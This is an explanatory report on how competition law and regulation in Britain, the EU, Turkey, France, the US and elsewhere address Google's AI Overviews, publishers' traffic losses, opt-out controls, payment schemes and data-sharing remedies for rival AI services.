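The think tank ICLE, which considers the market for AI assistants contestable, argues in its white paper *Groundhog Day for Publishers* against using competition law to get publishers paid. The paper accepts that AI Overviews reduce visits, but says that copyright law should determine whether AI firms may use publishers' work and on what terms. Courts have not settled many of those questions, and the paper argues that a competition authority would prejudge them if it ordered opt-outs or negotiations now.

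ICLE describes three situations in which publishers could lose visits but antitrust law would offer little or no basis for action:

- A new AI firm without a dominant position offers summaries. They may hurt publishers as much as Google's do, but the firm has no market power to abuse.
- Google offers the summaries only through Gemini, outside its search engine. If Google doesn't dominate the market for AI assistants, there is no reason to intervene just because publishers lose visits.
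- Google puts summaries in search but signs licences with only some publishers. The rest may lose out, but a firm can generally choose its suppliers.

These examples show that lost traffic alone doesn't prove a competition problem. To win a lawsuit, publishers must identify something Google does to them besides answering its users' questions.

They are less effective against the monopsony theory, which depends on Google's ability to make publishers hand over content. A new AI firm usually cannot do this, because publishers can block its crawler and stay in Google's results. Gemini is a less clear case. Google currently lets publishers keep their pages out of the Gemini app without affecting search. If it withdrew that option, it could use its power in search to obtain content for Gemini, whatever Gemini's share of the assistant market. Selective licences raise a problem of forced supply only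 if Google pays a few publishers and uses the others' articles without a licence.

Copyright may also be of limited use to a publisher that depends on Google, because the publisher may have to forgo payment to stay visible there. When France introduced a right for press publishers, Google announced that it would display protected extracts only if publishers let it do so for free, as ICLE itself recounts.

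ICLE sees a more serious danger to rival AI firms. Google puts its own summaries at the top of a search page that most people already use, so they may never try ChatGPT or Claude. An AI firm that sued over this could show antitrust injury more easily than the newspapers, because it competes with Google for the same users. But ICLE describes the problem as tying AI Overviews to search, and Mehta has twice treated those as one product. The rival would probably do better to argue that Google uses AI Overviews to protect its search monopoly, though it would then have to overcome the defence that Google had merely improved its search engine.

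### When the displacing firm is an entrant

Chegg's decline shows that a monopoly lawsuit could do little about much of the displacement. Its share price collapsed in May 2023, a year before AI Overviews became standard in the United States, because students were turning to ChatGPT. Even if Chegg had won against Google, it could have claimed only for the harm that Google's illegal conduct caused. The students who left for ChatGPT preferred it, and competition law exists partly to let customers switch to services they prefer.

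Publishers can sue an entrant for copyright infringement without showing that the entrant has market power. Abu-Fadel reports that a federal appeals court recently upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence. That gives publishers a stronger precedent than a trial court ruling would, though Ross copied editorial material as well as facts.

In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed part of a lawsuit against OpenAI by the digital publisher Ziff Davis, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Ziff Davis had told crawlers not to copy its sites, but Stein held that it hadn't shown that such an instruction counts as a technical barrier under the law against bypassing copy protection. He also ruled that copyright law overrides Ziff Davis's state-law claim of unjust enrichment. A publisher that wants to keep crawlers out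 should therefore block them, since a written request may not be enough.

Some losses fall outside both copyright and antitrust law. If a new assistant gives the date a hospital ward will close, in its own words, it probably doesn't infringe copyright. If the firm behind it has no market power, the firm doesn't violate the Sherman Act either. The local newspaper can block the assistant's crawler, but the assistant may find the date in another paper. Only new legislation or public funding could make up for the loss, unless the newspaper can earn more directly from readers.

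ChatGPT leads the market for AI assistants, but OpenAI has much less power over publishers than Google does, because a publisher can block OpenAI and keep nearly all of its traffic. That could change if readers came to rely on ChatGPT to find news. OpenAI could then demand free content in return for visits, as Google can now, and the monopsony theory might apply to it as well.

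## Orders that give publishers control or payment

Judge Mehta thought antitrust law couldn't substitute for legislation on the harm AI may do to publishers. Britain already has a law that lets its competition regulator, the CMA, set rules for Google without first proving that it did anything illegal. In June 2026 the CMA used this law to order Google to let publishers withhold their work from its AI. Authorities in the EU, Turkey and France are relying on older laws against the abuse of a dominant position. The British order gives publishers control but no payment, while the Turkish and French cases also concern what platforms should pay.

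### Rules set in advance and cases about abuse

In Britain, the CMA first designates a firm as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity. To qualify, the firm must have a large amount of market power there that is likely to last, and its position must be strategically significant. The CMA notes that designation does not imply that the firm has acted anti-competitively. It can then impose conduct requirements on the firm, but each must be proportionate, which means that it must achieve its aim, be no more burdensome than necessary, be the least burdensome of any equally effective options, and do no harm out of proportion to its aim.

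In an abuse case, the authority has to show that a firm is dominant and that a particular practice is abusive. It can then fine the firm and order it to stop. These cases often take years, so authorities can sometimes impose temporary orders, called interim measures, during the investigation.

The legal route an authority chooses affects what it has to prove. In the United States, Judge Mehta rejected the tying claims partly because he saw search and AI Overviews as one product. The CMA didn't have to decide whether they were, because the British act lets it stop a designated firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its services alongside another. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* applies this power to publishers that need Google Search and have to accept the use of their content in AI as well.

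The British process was also fairly quick. The CMA began its designation investigation in January 2025, designated Google on 10 October and imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June 2026, almost 17 months after the investigation began. But a conduct requirement applies only to designated firms and only to later conduct. If OpenAI gained similar power over publishers, the CMA would have to designate it separately. Publishers also can't use the requirement to recover money for articles Google used in 2024.

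### What Google has to do in Britain

The requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, apart from one part that starts three months later. It runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it. Google must offer publishers controls over these uses of their pages:

| Use | Smallest unit a publisher can withhold | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features | A directory | 3 December 2026 |
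| Grounding the same features | A single page | 3 March 2027 |
| Training the models behind these features | Not specified | 3 December 2026 |
| Training and grounding AI services outside search, such as Gemini | Not specified | 3 December 2026 |

Training includes fine-tuning, which the CMA had left out of its January proposal. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune a model on pages they had withheld from grounding. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic, and that excluding pages could make Google worse at ranking them. Google later told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of further fine-tuning of the models used only to write AI answers in search. Google could not remove pages it had already used, and the CMA did not ask it to.

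Publishers also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A newspaper might feel it had to appear in AI Overviews because they are prominent, but prefer to stay out of AI Mode. The CMA thought separate controls would be too complicated and saw no evidence that publishers needed them. It also did not make Google separate training from grounding in services such as Gemini. Google had argued that publishers would allow grounding, which brings them traffic, but refuse the training that makes the products possible.

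Google may not penalise publishers for using the controls, for example by lowering their pages in ordinary search results. It also may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same pages from someone else. The CMA makes an exception for open-source datasets because anyone can use them. Publishers objected that some of these datasets contain material copied without permission.

Publishers anywhere in the world can use the controls, but they cover only answers shown to people in Britain. An American magazine can use them to keep its reviews out of AI answers that British users see. The CMA didn't want to limit the controls to British publishers, because foreign sites that couldn't withdraw might then pick up traffic from British sites that did.

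### Attribution and data on clicks

Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' material clearly and accurately in AI answers, and give users a clear way to reach the source. Many publishers asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. An earlier draft would have had Google credit every source that made a significant contribution, which Google warned could force it to list dozens of sources. The CMA dropped that wording and left the design of the attribution to Google.

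Better attribution may protect a newspaper's reputation more than its income. The CMA found that the click-through rate on links inside AI Overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, perhaps partly because Google changed how it displayed them. But people still rarely click these links, so the rate would have to rise much more to replace the lost visits.

The rules on data could matter more. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary for website owners, Google must tell publishers how often their links appear in its AI features, how many clicks those links get, and the ratio between the two. It can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It must also label visits from AI features so a newspaper can check in its own records whether those visitors stay longer or subscribe more often. The CMA preferred this to a quality score calculated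 by Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

With these labels, publishers can test Google's claim that AI answers send them better visitors. Publishers still can't see how many people would have visited their sites if they hadn't read the AI answer. A publisher could estimate that number by withholding some pages from AI answers and comparing their traffic with that of similar pages it left in.

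### Why the CMA rejected separate crawlers

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, or three for search, training and grounding. Publishers could then block the AI crawlers themselves and see in their server logs what Google copied and for what purpose. The research project Shaping Competition in the Digital Age reported that several participants in the CMA's discussions called for separate crawlers and that some doubted an opt-out would work.

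The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective. Under the proportionality test, it then had to choose the less burdensome option. Google estimated that separate crawlers would cost it more than £150 million a year, with further costs for retraining its models. Websites would also pay to send the same pages twice. The CMA made a rough estimate of that cost by assuming that an AI crawler would add 30% to Google's crawling, based on the size of OpenAI's crawlers, and that Google refreshes its index monthly:

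- extra data per month: 100 million gigabytes × 0.30 = 30 million gigabytes
- extra data per year: 30 million × 12 = 360 million gigabytes
- cost at $0.12 per gigabyte: about $43 million

This comes to about £25 million a year when converted to pounds, discounted and averaged over five years, with no cost in the first year. The CMA doubled the figure to £50 million a year for the case where crawlers copy twice as much data.

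Cloudflare disputed this reasoning, arguing that Google already runs several crawlers and that a site that blocked the AI crawler would have less traffic to serve. The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers are much smaller than Googlebot, which made about half of all crawler requests in May 2025. Google described its cost estimates as only a rough guide, and the CMA relied on their general size. Even if the estimates were several times too high, running two crawlers would probably still cost more than adding a setting.

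The decision therefore depends on whether a separate crawler and an opt-out setting are equally effective. A separate crawler would protect publishers less than it seems to. A newspaper that wants to appear in search has to let the search crawler copy its pages, and Google could pass those copies to its AI systems internally. Someone would need to check Google's systems under either option. Separate crawlers have a clearer advantage for charging, because a publisher could set a price for each visit by the AI crawler and still let the search crawler in for free. An opt-out setting doesn't allow this.

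The CMA also weakened the checks meant to make the controls trustworthy. In January it had proposed an independent audit at the start, with tests to find withheld pages in AI answers. The final version replaced this with an implementation plan and compliance reports written by Google. The reports are due every six months in the first year and usually once a year after that. The CMA can still order an outside investigation if it has concerns. But many publishers asked for separate crawlers because they didn't trust Google to keep the uses separate, and an initial audit would have addressed that worry directly.

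### Can an opt-out improve bargaining?

The CMA expects publishers to negotiate better deals once they can credibly refuse. A few publishers told the CMA that they would use the control or rely on it in talks with Google, and one said withholding consent was its main source of leverage. The CMA also thought the control could discipline Google even if publishers rarely used it.

Part of the CMA's reasoning suggests the opposite. When it considered whether users would suffer, it said that Google's index is so large that Google could probably find substitutes for withheld pages. That would protect users, but it also means that most publishers have little to bargain with. The two conclusions are consistent only if a few publishers have material Google can't replace. The CMA seems to expect this, since it thought Google would make deals with "key publishers".

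Control over single pages could help other publishers too. Take the earlier example, with invented numbers, in which an article gets 62 visits if it is in the AI summary. It gets 60 if the publisher refuses and the summary survives, and 100 if the summary disappears. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles, five of them exclusive, and withholding an exclusive has a 50% chance of removing the summary. An exclusive it withholds then gets 80 visits on average:

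- everything in: 100 × 62 = 6,200 visits
- everything out: 95 × 60 + 5 × 80 = 6,100 visits
- only the exclusives out: 95 × 62 + 5 × 80 = 6,290 visits

The newspaper loses visits by withdrawing its whole site but gains 90 by withdrawing only five pages. It can now ask Google to pay at least the value of those 90 visits for putting the pages back. It has no such leverage with the other 95 pages, because it would lose visits by withdrawing them.

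Page-level control protects an exclusive only if it takes effect quickly, because rival papers can rewrite the story within hours. Publishers asked for fast controls that their own software could operate. Google argued that requiring this would be disproportionate. The CMA settled on the words "effectively and efficiently" and will discuss the details with Google before the page-level control starts in March 2027.

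DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, wanted an opt-in, under which Google could use a publisher's articles only after the publisher had agreed. This would give small groups of publishers a stronger starting position than an opt-out. In the earlier example of ten newspapers covering the same council meeting, each gets 100 visits if none takes part, and the first to join alone gets 80, so no paper gains by joining first under an opt-in. Under an opt-out, all ten start inside and none gains by leaving alone.

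Google could still break up such a group cheaply. It would have to compensate the first paper to join for at most 38 lost visits, the difference between 100 and the 62 each paper gets once all have joined. The other nine would then gain by joining even without compensation. To prevent this, the papers would need to negotiate together, or a regulator would need to make Google offer them all the same terms.

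The British control has so far had little visible effect on participation in AI Overviews. Liu's study, which ran until mid-November, found that hardly any sites had left. The study covered the setting Google had already introduced, which did not let publishers control individual pages. Most of the data publishers need was also not yet due.

### Why payment was left for later

DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to move faster on fair terms, including payment. The CMA chose to see first whether control and better data improve publishers' position. It also wanted to avoid interfering with the government's separate work on copyright and AI. It will watch how many publishers use the controls and whether Google signs more deals. If necessary, it will bring forward measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value".

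Waiting hurts publishers that are already losing visits, but the CMA would have had little basis for setting a price in June. It estimated British web publishers' digital revenue at between £3.5 billion and £9 billion a year, depending on the method. Protecting 0.2% of that would be worth roughly £6 million to £17 million a year. These figures illustrate how small a benefit would justify the order, but they can't be used to work out how much Google earns from using any particular article in its AI answers.

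British law already gives the CMA a way to set a price. The CMA could require Google to offer fair and reasonable payment terms. If Google broke that requirement and other measures failed, the CMA could ask Google and a publisher for one final offer each and choose one of the two offers. The June order contains no payment requirement, so the CMA can't use this power yet.

### The European Commission's investigation

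The European Commission opened its own case, AT.40983, on 9 December 2025. It is investigating the use of publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the use of creators' YouTube videos to train AI, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026).

The Commission has two theories of how this could cause harm. Google may be exploiting publishers and creators by imposing unfair terms on them, without suitable payment or a realistic way to refuse. It may also be shutting out rival AI developers by giving itself privileged access to the material. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them, while YouTube's rules forbid other companies from training AI on those videos.

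The second theory looks stronger for videos than for articles. Rival AI firms can't lawfully get the same access to YouTube as Google, but they can copy a newspaper's website unless the newspaper blocks them, a point that counted against the publishers in the Helena case. For articles, the Commission would have to rely more on the difference in price, since Google gets most of them free and its rivals increasingly pay.

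In an earlier complaint to the Commission, quoted by PYMNTS, a group of publishers said they had lost traffic, readers and revenue because of AI Overviews. Google's new opt-out has since changed the case. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission asked whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search experience.

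If most publishers answer that they won't opt out, the Commission could conclude either that they depend too heavily on Google's AI features to have a real choice, or that they find the links worth having. Asking what would change their minds should help distinguish these explanations. Publishers that asked only for better data would be in a different position from those that couldn't risk losing any visibility. Even with a good opt-out, the Commission would still have to decide about past conduct, payment and YouTube.

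Five French publishing and digital marketing groups, representing magazines, specialist titles and independent news sites among others, added a complaint in a statement dated 29 October 2026. Google had introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode in France only on 22 July, after announcing the opt-out. The groups say publishers still have no effective control over the use of their work. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures.

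The complainants' evidence could be valuable because AI Overviews launched late in France, so French sites before and after July can be compared with similar sites in countries that already had the feature. The Commission's investigation was still open when they complained, and it has no legal deadline. It could end with binding changes to Google's conduct or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

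### Turkey's interim order

Turkey's competition authority moved faster. It began a preliminary inquiry on 27 August 2026 and adopted interim measures on 8 October. It made them public on 2 November in the Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation Launched and Interim Measures Introduced on Google* (2026), together with a full investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode. While the investigation continues, Google must do three things, according to Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*:

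- treat news publishers without discrimination
- offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content
- let them decide on AI use without any effect on their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google

The third duty resembles the British one. The other two go further, and equal treatment could matter most for bargaining. In the example of the ten newspapers, Google could no longer pay one to join and get the other nine without paying them. If it offered the first paper the value of 38 visits, it would have to offer the others comparable terms, so its bill could rise to the value of 380 visits, the whole amount the ten papers lose.

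"Economic value" is harder to apply. In the earlier example, four newspapers reported the same hospital closure. A rule based on what each newspaper adds alone would pay them nothing, while a rule based on what they add together would give them a payment to share. The authority's announcement doesn't specify which method to use. It also sets no deadline or technical standard for the opt-out, so Google could formally comply while arguing for a very low value.

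The preliminary inquiry also looked at whether Google's AI features shut out competing chatbots. The full investigation could therefore cover harm to Google's rivals as well as to publishers. An interim order doesn't establish that Google broke the law.

### France's payment right and the Meta ruling

A 2019 French law, which implements the EU directive mentioned earlier, gives publishers a right to payment when online platforms reuse their articles. This is called a neighbouring right because it exists alongside copyright. The law also requires platforms to give publishers the information they need to work out what they are owed.

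The right alone did not get publishers paid. In 2020, after Google insisted on free licences, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered it to negotiate. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to do so in good faith, and another €250 million in 2024 for breaking commitments Google had made to settle the dispute. Google did sign deals, but five years after the law passed, a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, heard that the law had not achieved what legislators intended and that Google had negotiated only because the competition authority stepped in.

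Meta's payments stopped after its 2021 agreement with an alliance of general newspapers expired on 31 January 2025. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), the two sides then disagreed about how much Meta should pay and which uses of articles the right covered. Publishers complained that Meta was offering far less than before and refusing to share the data they needed to assess the offer.

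On 8 July 2026, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with publishers (*Related rights*, 2026). Meta had 15 days to hand over financial information, according to PPC Land's *France forces Meta to negotiate with publishers within 15 days*. The order is an interim measure. The authority found only that Meta was likely to hold a dominant position in personal social networking in Europe, and it did not set a price (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026).

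In August a French press association asked the authority to treat Google the same way over AI Overviews. The association wants Google to return to negotiations and develop a payment plan, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). Granting the request could give publishers more than the British opt-out, because large associations would negotiate for many titles at once and Google couldn't rely on each newspaper's fear of being the only one to leave.

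But the Meta ruling may not transfer easily to AI answers. That dispute was about articles shared on Meta's services, and Meta had already paid for them under the neighbouring right. Since that right doesn't cover facts, Google can argue that it owes nothing for an AI Overview that gives the date of a ward closure in its own words. Publishers would have a better case if an answer reproduces substantial passages, or if they can show that Google's terms for using their pages are abusive even without a specific right to payment.

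Negotiations can also take a long time while publishers lose money. A bill in the Assemblée nationale would let either side go to France's media regulator if they haven't agreed within three months. It would also bar platforms from reducing the visibility of a publisher's articles during the talks. This would remove one of the platforms' strongest threats, since a newspaper that is losing its readers can't hold out for long.

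### What bargaining codes have achieved

Australia and Canada have tried to solve the problem of delay with arbitration. Under Australia's code, which became law in 2021, a platform and a news business that can't agree each submit one final offer, and an arbitrator normally has to choose one of the two. Suppose the arbitrator thinks a year of news is worth $5 million. If the publisher asks for $10 million and the platform offers $2 million, the platform wins because its offer is closer. If the publisher had asked for $7 million, it would have won. This gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers, and many disputes should settle before the arbitrator has to choose.

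Australia's code applies only to platforms that the government designates, and by the end of 2024 it had designated none. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, until the government agreed to change the code. Google and Facebook then signed deals with publishers, and the government did not designate either company. The Australian Treasury had counted more than 30 of these deals by late 2022. In its January consultation, the CMA cited the code's data-sharing rules as an example of transparency that led to voluntary agreements.

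The deals depended on the platforms' willingness to renew them. Meta announced in March 2024 that it wouldn't renew its Australian agreements. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news from its services again. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge on large platforms that would apply whether or not they carried news. Platforms could reduce the charge by paying publishers.

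After Canada passed its Online News Act in 2023, Meta carried out its threat to block news on Facebook and Instagram. The block began in August 2023 and is still in place, so publishers lost both the payments they had hoped for and the readers those services used to send. Google continued to carry news and negotiated a fixed contribution of C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, although officials had earlier estimated that it would owe about C$172 million. A collective divides the money among news organisations largely according to how many journalists they employ, with limits on the share that goes to broadcasters. Small papers therefore receive some of the money without having to show that their articles are irreplaceable.

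An AI platform might avoid a code like these without removing news. If the code applied only when a platform displayed articles or linked to them, the platform could take the facts from newspapers and leave out the links, and publishers would lose both visits and payment. A code for AI would have to cover answers based on news, and it would need records of which articles the platform had used.

### Compulsory licences

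In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Rights holders couldn't refuse, but developers would pay a share of revenue once their systems earned money. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a central body would collect the money and distribute it to rights holders.

This approach differs from the others in who benefits and who controls the price:

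| Approach | Who gains most | Who decides the price | How a platform can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, as in Britain | Publishers with material Google can't replace | The parties, if they negotiate | Use another publisher's version |
| Duty to negotiate, as in France | Members of large press associations | The parties, under supervision | Delay, withhold data or dispute what the right covers |
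| Final-offer arbitration, as in Australia and Canada | News businesses that qualify | An arbitrator, if talks fail | Sign a few deals early or drop news |
| Compulsory licence, as proposed in India | All eligible rights holders | A public committee | Assign revenue to products outside the licence |

A compulsory licence solves the problem of publishers acting alone, because none of them has to refuse access to be paid. It also prevents an AI firm from paying only the largest publishers. But if the official rate were too low, every publisher would be underpaid, and one with exclusive reporting couldn't negotiate a higher rate. A newspaper also couldn't keep its work out of AI altogether.

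The amount of money to share could depend on how revenue is defined. Suppose a firm earns £100 million from AI subscriptions and £900 million from advertising on search pages with AI answers. At a rate of 1%, it would owe £1 million if only subscriptions counted and £10 million if the advertising did too. Google could benefit from a narrow definition, because it offers AI Overviews for free and earns money from the search page around them.

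The Indian proposal also concerns training rather than grounding. Newspapers would receive payment for archives used to train models, but would still need an opt-out, a negotiation or a separate licence to settle disputes over the use of new articles in AI answers.

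## Orders that open search and distribution to rival AI services

Some orders try to reduce Google's lead over other AI platforms, which opt-outs and payment rules leave intact. These orders require Google to share search data, give up exclusive contracts and open its phones to competing assistants. They aim to let more platforms compete, whether or not publishers get paid. Most date from December 2025 or later, and some have yet to take effect, so there is very little evidence about their results.

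### What a rival can learn from Google's search data

A search engine improves by recording what people do with its results. Suppose 1,000 people ask Google when the hospital ward will close. The hospital's home page comes first and gets 40 clicks, while the local newspaper's report comes third and gets 300. People usually favour the top result, so the newspaper's lead is strong evidence that its report answers the question better. A rival that has received the question only five times has too few clicks to tell a pattern from chance.

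With Google's records, the rival could add the newspaper's report to its index and send its crawler back there more often. When someone asked its chatbot about the ward, the retrieval system could then fetch the report instead of the home page. This would improve the answer without any change to the language model.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with other search engines since March 2024, but hardly anyone took up Google's offer. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must provide. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an official set of questions and answers about the order, lists the required data as people's queries, their language and type of device, the results they saw, the position of each result and what people did with it. Chatbots that search the web can also apply for the data. Google does not have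 to share its ranking algorithms, and recipients still need their own copies of the web pages.

The new data will also be much fresher. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had earlier offered quarterly data that was on average four and a half months old on arrival. Rivals will now get daily records, though each must be at least seven days old. The records will help them answer questions that people keep asking, but not questions about a closure that a hospital announced that morning.

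### What the privacy filter removes

People type their names, addresses and illnesses into search engines, so Google has to anonymise the data before sharing it. Its original filter released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. The loss mattered because small search engines already get plenty of common queries and mainly lack rare ones.

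The Commission's method has three main steps:

1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's searches to each other.
2. It drops queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords.
3. It makes details such as location less precise, and drops more queries if necessary, until each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others.

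Suppose 12 people ask when the children's ward in Carlisle will close. The old filter would have dropped the question because fewer than 30 people typed it. The new filter can keep it because the words are ordinary and the group of 1,000 consists of people with similar devices and locations, whatever they searched for. It would still drop a question that named a patient.

If someone gets a poor result and immediately rephrases the question, Google can tell that the first result failed, but a rival can't because it can't connect the two searches. The limit on long queries may especially hurt chatbots, because people tend to ask them longer questions than they type into a search engine.

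Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records and may not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor must check their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and every year after that. The Commission can reopen the decision if new tests show that the filter doesn't protect people well enough.

### Who can get the data and what it costs

A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A three-year-old firm that entered the EU last year therefore seems not to qualify. Recipients can use the data to ground a chatbot's answers but not to train a general-purpose AI model, and they may not systematically copy Google's results.

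Rijo reports that Google wanted to price the data by its value. The Commission instead set the price at the extra cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Google may add a further margin for very large recipients, which could include ChatGPT.

The recipients split shared running costs equally, which favours large ones. Suppose these costs are €10 million a year and five firms take the data, so that each pays €2 million:

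- with 50,000 users: €2 million ÷ 50,000 = €40 per user
- with 159 million users, as ChatGPT reported in the EU: about 1.3 cents per user

The total is hypothetical, but even a cost-based price may be too high for the smallest firms unless many others join. Google has until January 2027 to complete its price offer, and sharing starts that month.

### How generative AI changed United States v. Google

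The American remedies come from the case Google lost in 2024 over its default-placement contracts. No witness at the original trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the emergence of generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

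Generative AI made Mehta wary of a break-up and also gave him a reason to extend the order beyond search, because Google could use the same kinds of contract to promote Gemini.

Google objected that AI products were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta relied on a 2002 ruling against Microsoft, which had extended the remedies to newer technologies that might weaken Microsoft's dominance in operating systems. Mehta thought AI assistants could likewise weaken Google's dominance in search. He made AI firms eligible for Google's data if they planned to compete "in or with" the search market, so that OpenAI wouldn't have to turn ChatGPT into a conventional search engine to qualify.

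Mehta didn't accept that AI had already restored competition. Microsoft had added AI to Bing, but no new phone maker or browser developer had made Bing its default, and he knew of no market share Bing had gained from the change. Neeva, a search engine that used AI, had closed because it couldn't get enough distribution.

### One-year contracts and shared results

The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) took effect 60 days after 5 December 2025 and lasts six years. Google may still pay companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine or Gemini the default, but each contract must end within a year. Google can't require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, the Play Store, and it can't pay them to keep ChatGPT off their phones.

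A rival can now bid for a default position every year, but may lose every time. Suppose the position brings 100 million searches, and Google earns 5 cents on each while a newcomer earns 2 cents:

- the most the newcomer can bid without a loss: 100 million × $0.02 = $2 million
- the most Google can bid without a loss: 100 million × $0.05 = $5 million

Google can win with a bid just above $2 million and keep nearly $3 million. A shorter contract helps only a rival that can earn almost as much per search as Google, or whose investors will cover the losses.

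Google also has to share data and search results with approved competitors. The American order gives them less frequent information about users than the European one, but more help with running a search service:

| | EU order | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Records of searches | Daily, at least seven days old | At least two releases |
| Information about Google's index | Only the results users saw | Addresses of all indexed pages, crawl times and spam scores |
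| Live search results | None | For up to 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year, then less |
| Price | Extra cost plus a limited return | Marginal cost for data, ordinary commercial terms for results |
| Duration | Up to five years per recipient | Six years, with five-year licences for results |

Live results could be the most useful part for a new assistant. If it handled 10 million US queries a year, it could get Google's results for 4 million of them, choosing the queries its own index handled worst. The allowance shrinks over time to push rivals into building their own indexes. A firm that hadn't done so after five years would again be without Google's results.

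The judgment covers only queries from human users and excludes "synthetic queries". This could be a problem for assistants that answer one person's question by generating several searches, depending on how the court applies the term.

Google doesn't have to share user data until the Justice Department and the states, advised by a technical committee, have chosen privacy safeguards. Google then has up to six months to put them in place. The details are already in dispute, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the enforcers of going beyond the court's order.

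### What Mehta refused, and the appeals

Mehta refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser or to provide for a later sale of Android. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* explains that he called a sale of Chrome "a poor fit" because the government hadn't shown a strong enough causal link between Chrome and the harm. Google had kept rivals out with contracts, and it had not used Chrome or Android to impose those contracts.

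He also refused to require screens on which users choose a search engine, because he saw no proof that they increase competition. Evidence from Europe partly supports his view. According to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*, University of Antwerp researchers found that the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser, while Google kept around 90% of search.

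The government had also asked for publishers to have more choice over Google's use of their content. Mehta said this was unrelated to Google's illegal conduct. Publishers in the United States therefore got nothing directly from the government's victory.

Mehta's most contested refusal was to ban payments for default placement, which cost Google $26.3 billion in 2021. He thought a ban would badly hurt the browser developers and phone makers that depend on this money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, argues that he considered those harms too early. The department says a judge must first find a remedy that restores competition, and can weigh side effects only when choosing between remedies that would work. The states also want a ban. Without one, they say, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's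 defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

The department has the stronger argument about incentives, because Mehta himself accepted that Google's partners would tend to stay with the company that could pay most. But a ban on payments might not open the market quickly. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers, so Apple might keep it as the default without being paid, which would save Google billions.

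The department's cross-appeal does not try to revive the sale of Chrome. Google's appeal challenges both the 2024 ruling and the remedies. Google argues that a contract isn't exclusive if it lets a partner deal with rivals, and that Google won its position with the best product and price. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, has urged the appeals court to reverse Mehta's order, partly because it covers AI markets in which no court has found a violation. Google and the department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A win for Google on the 2024 ruling would remove the basis for all the American remedies but leave the European ones in place.

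### Favouring Google's own services on the results page

Even a good rival service needs to be visible. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had illegally ranked its own services above similar ones from other companies, a practice known as self-preferencing. It fined Google €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026). The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) orders Google to stop the practice, to explain how it will do so and to pay further penalties if it fails to comply.

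The decision covers nine Google services, including shopping, flights, hotels, translation and games. One of them, a panel of sports results, competes directly with content companies such as the French sports paper L'Équipe.

AI Overviews are not among the nine. The Commission opened the case in March 2024, before Google had introduced them widely, and its legal test doesn't suit them well. The test requires that Google offer a service distinct from its search engine, that similar outside services appear in its results, and that Google treat its own service better. A panel can count as distinct if people use it to compare offers or play a game, or if Google fills it from a selected group of suppliers instead of the whole web. The sports panel counted as distinct because Google mostly uses licensed data there.

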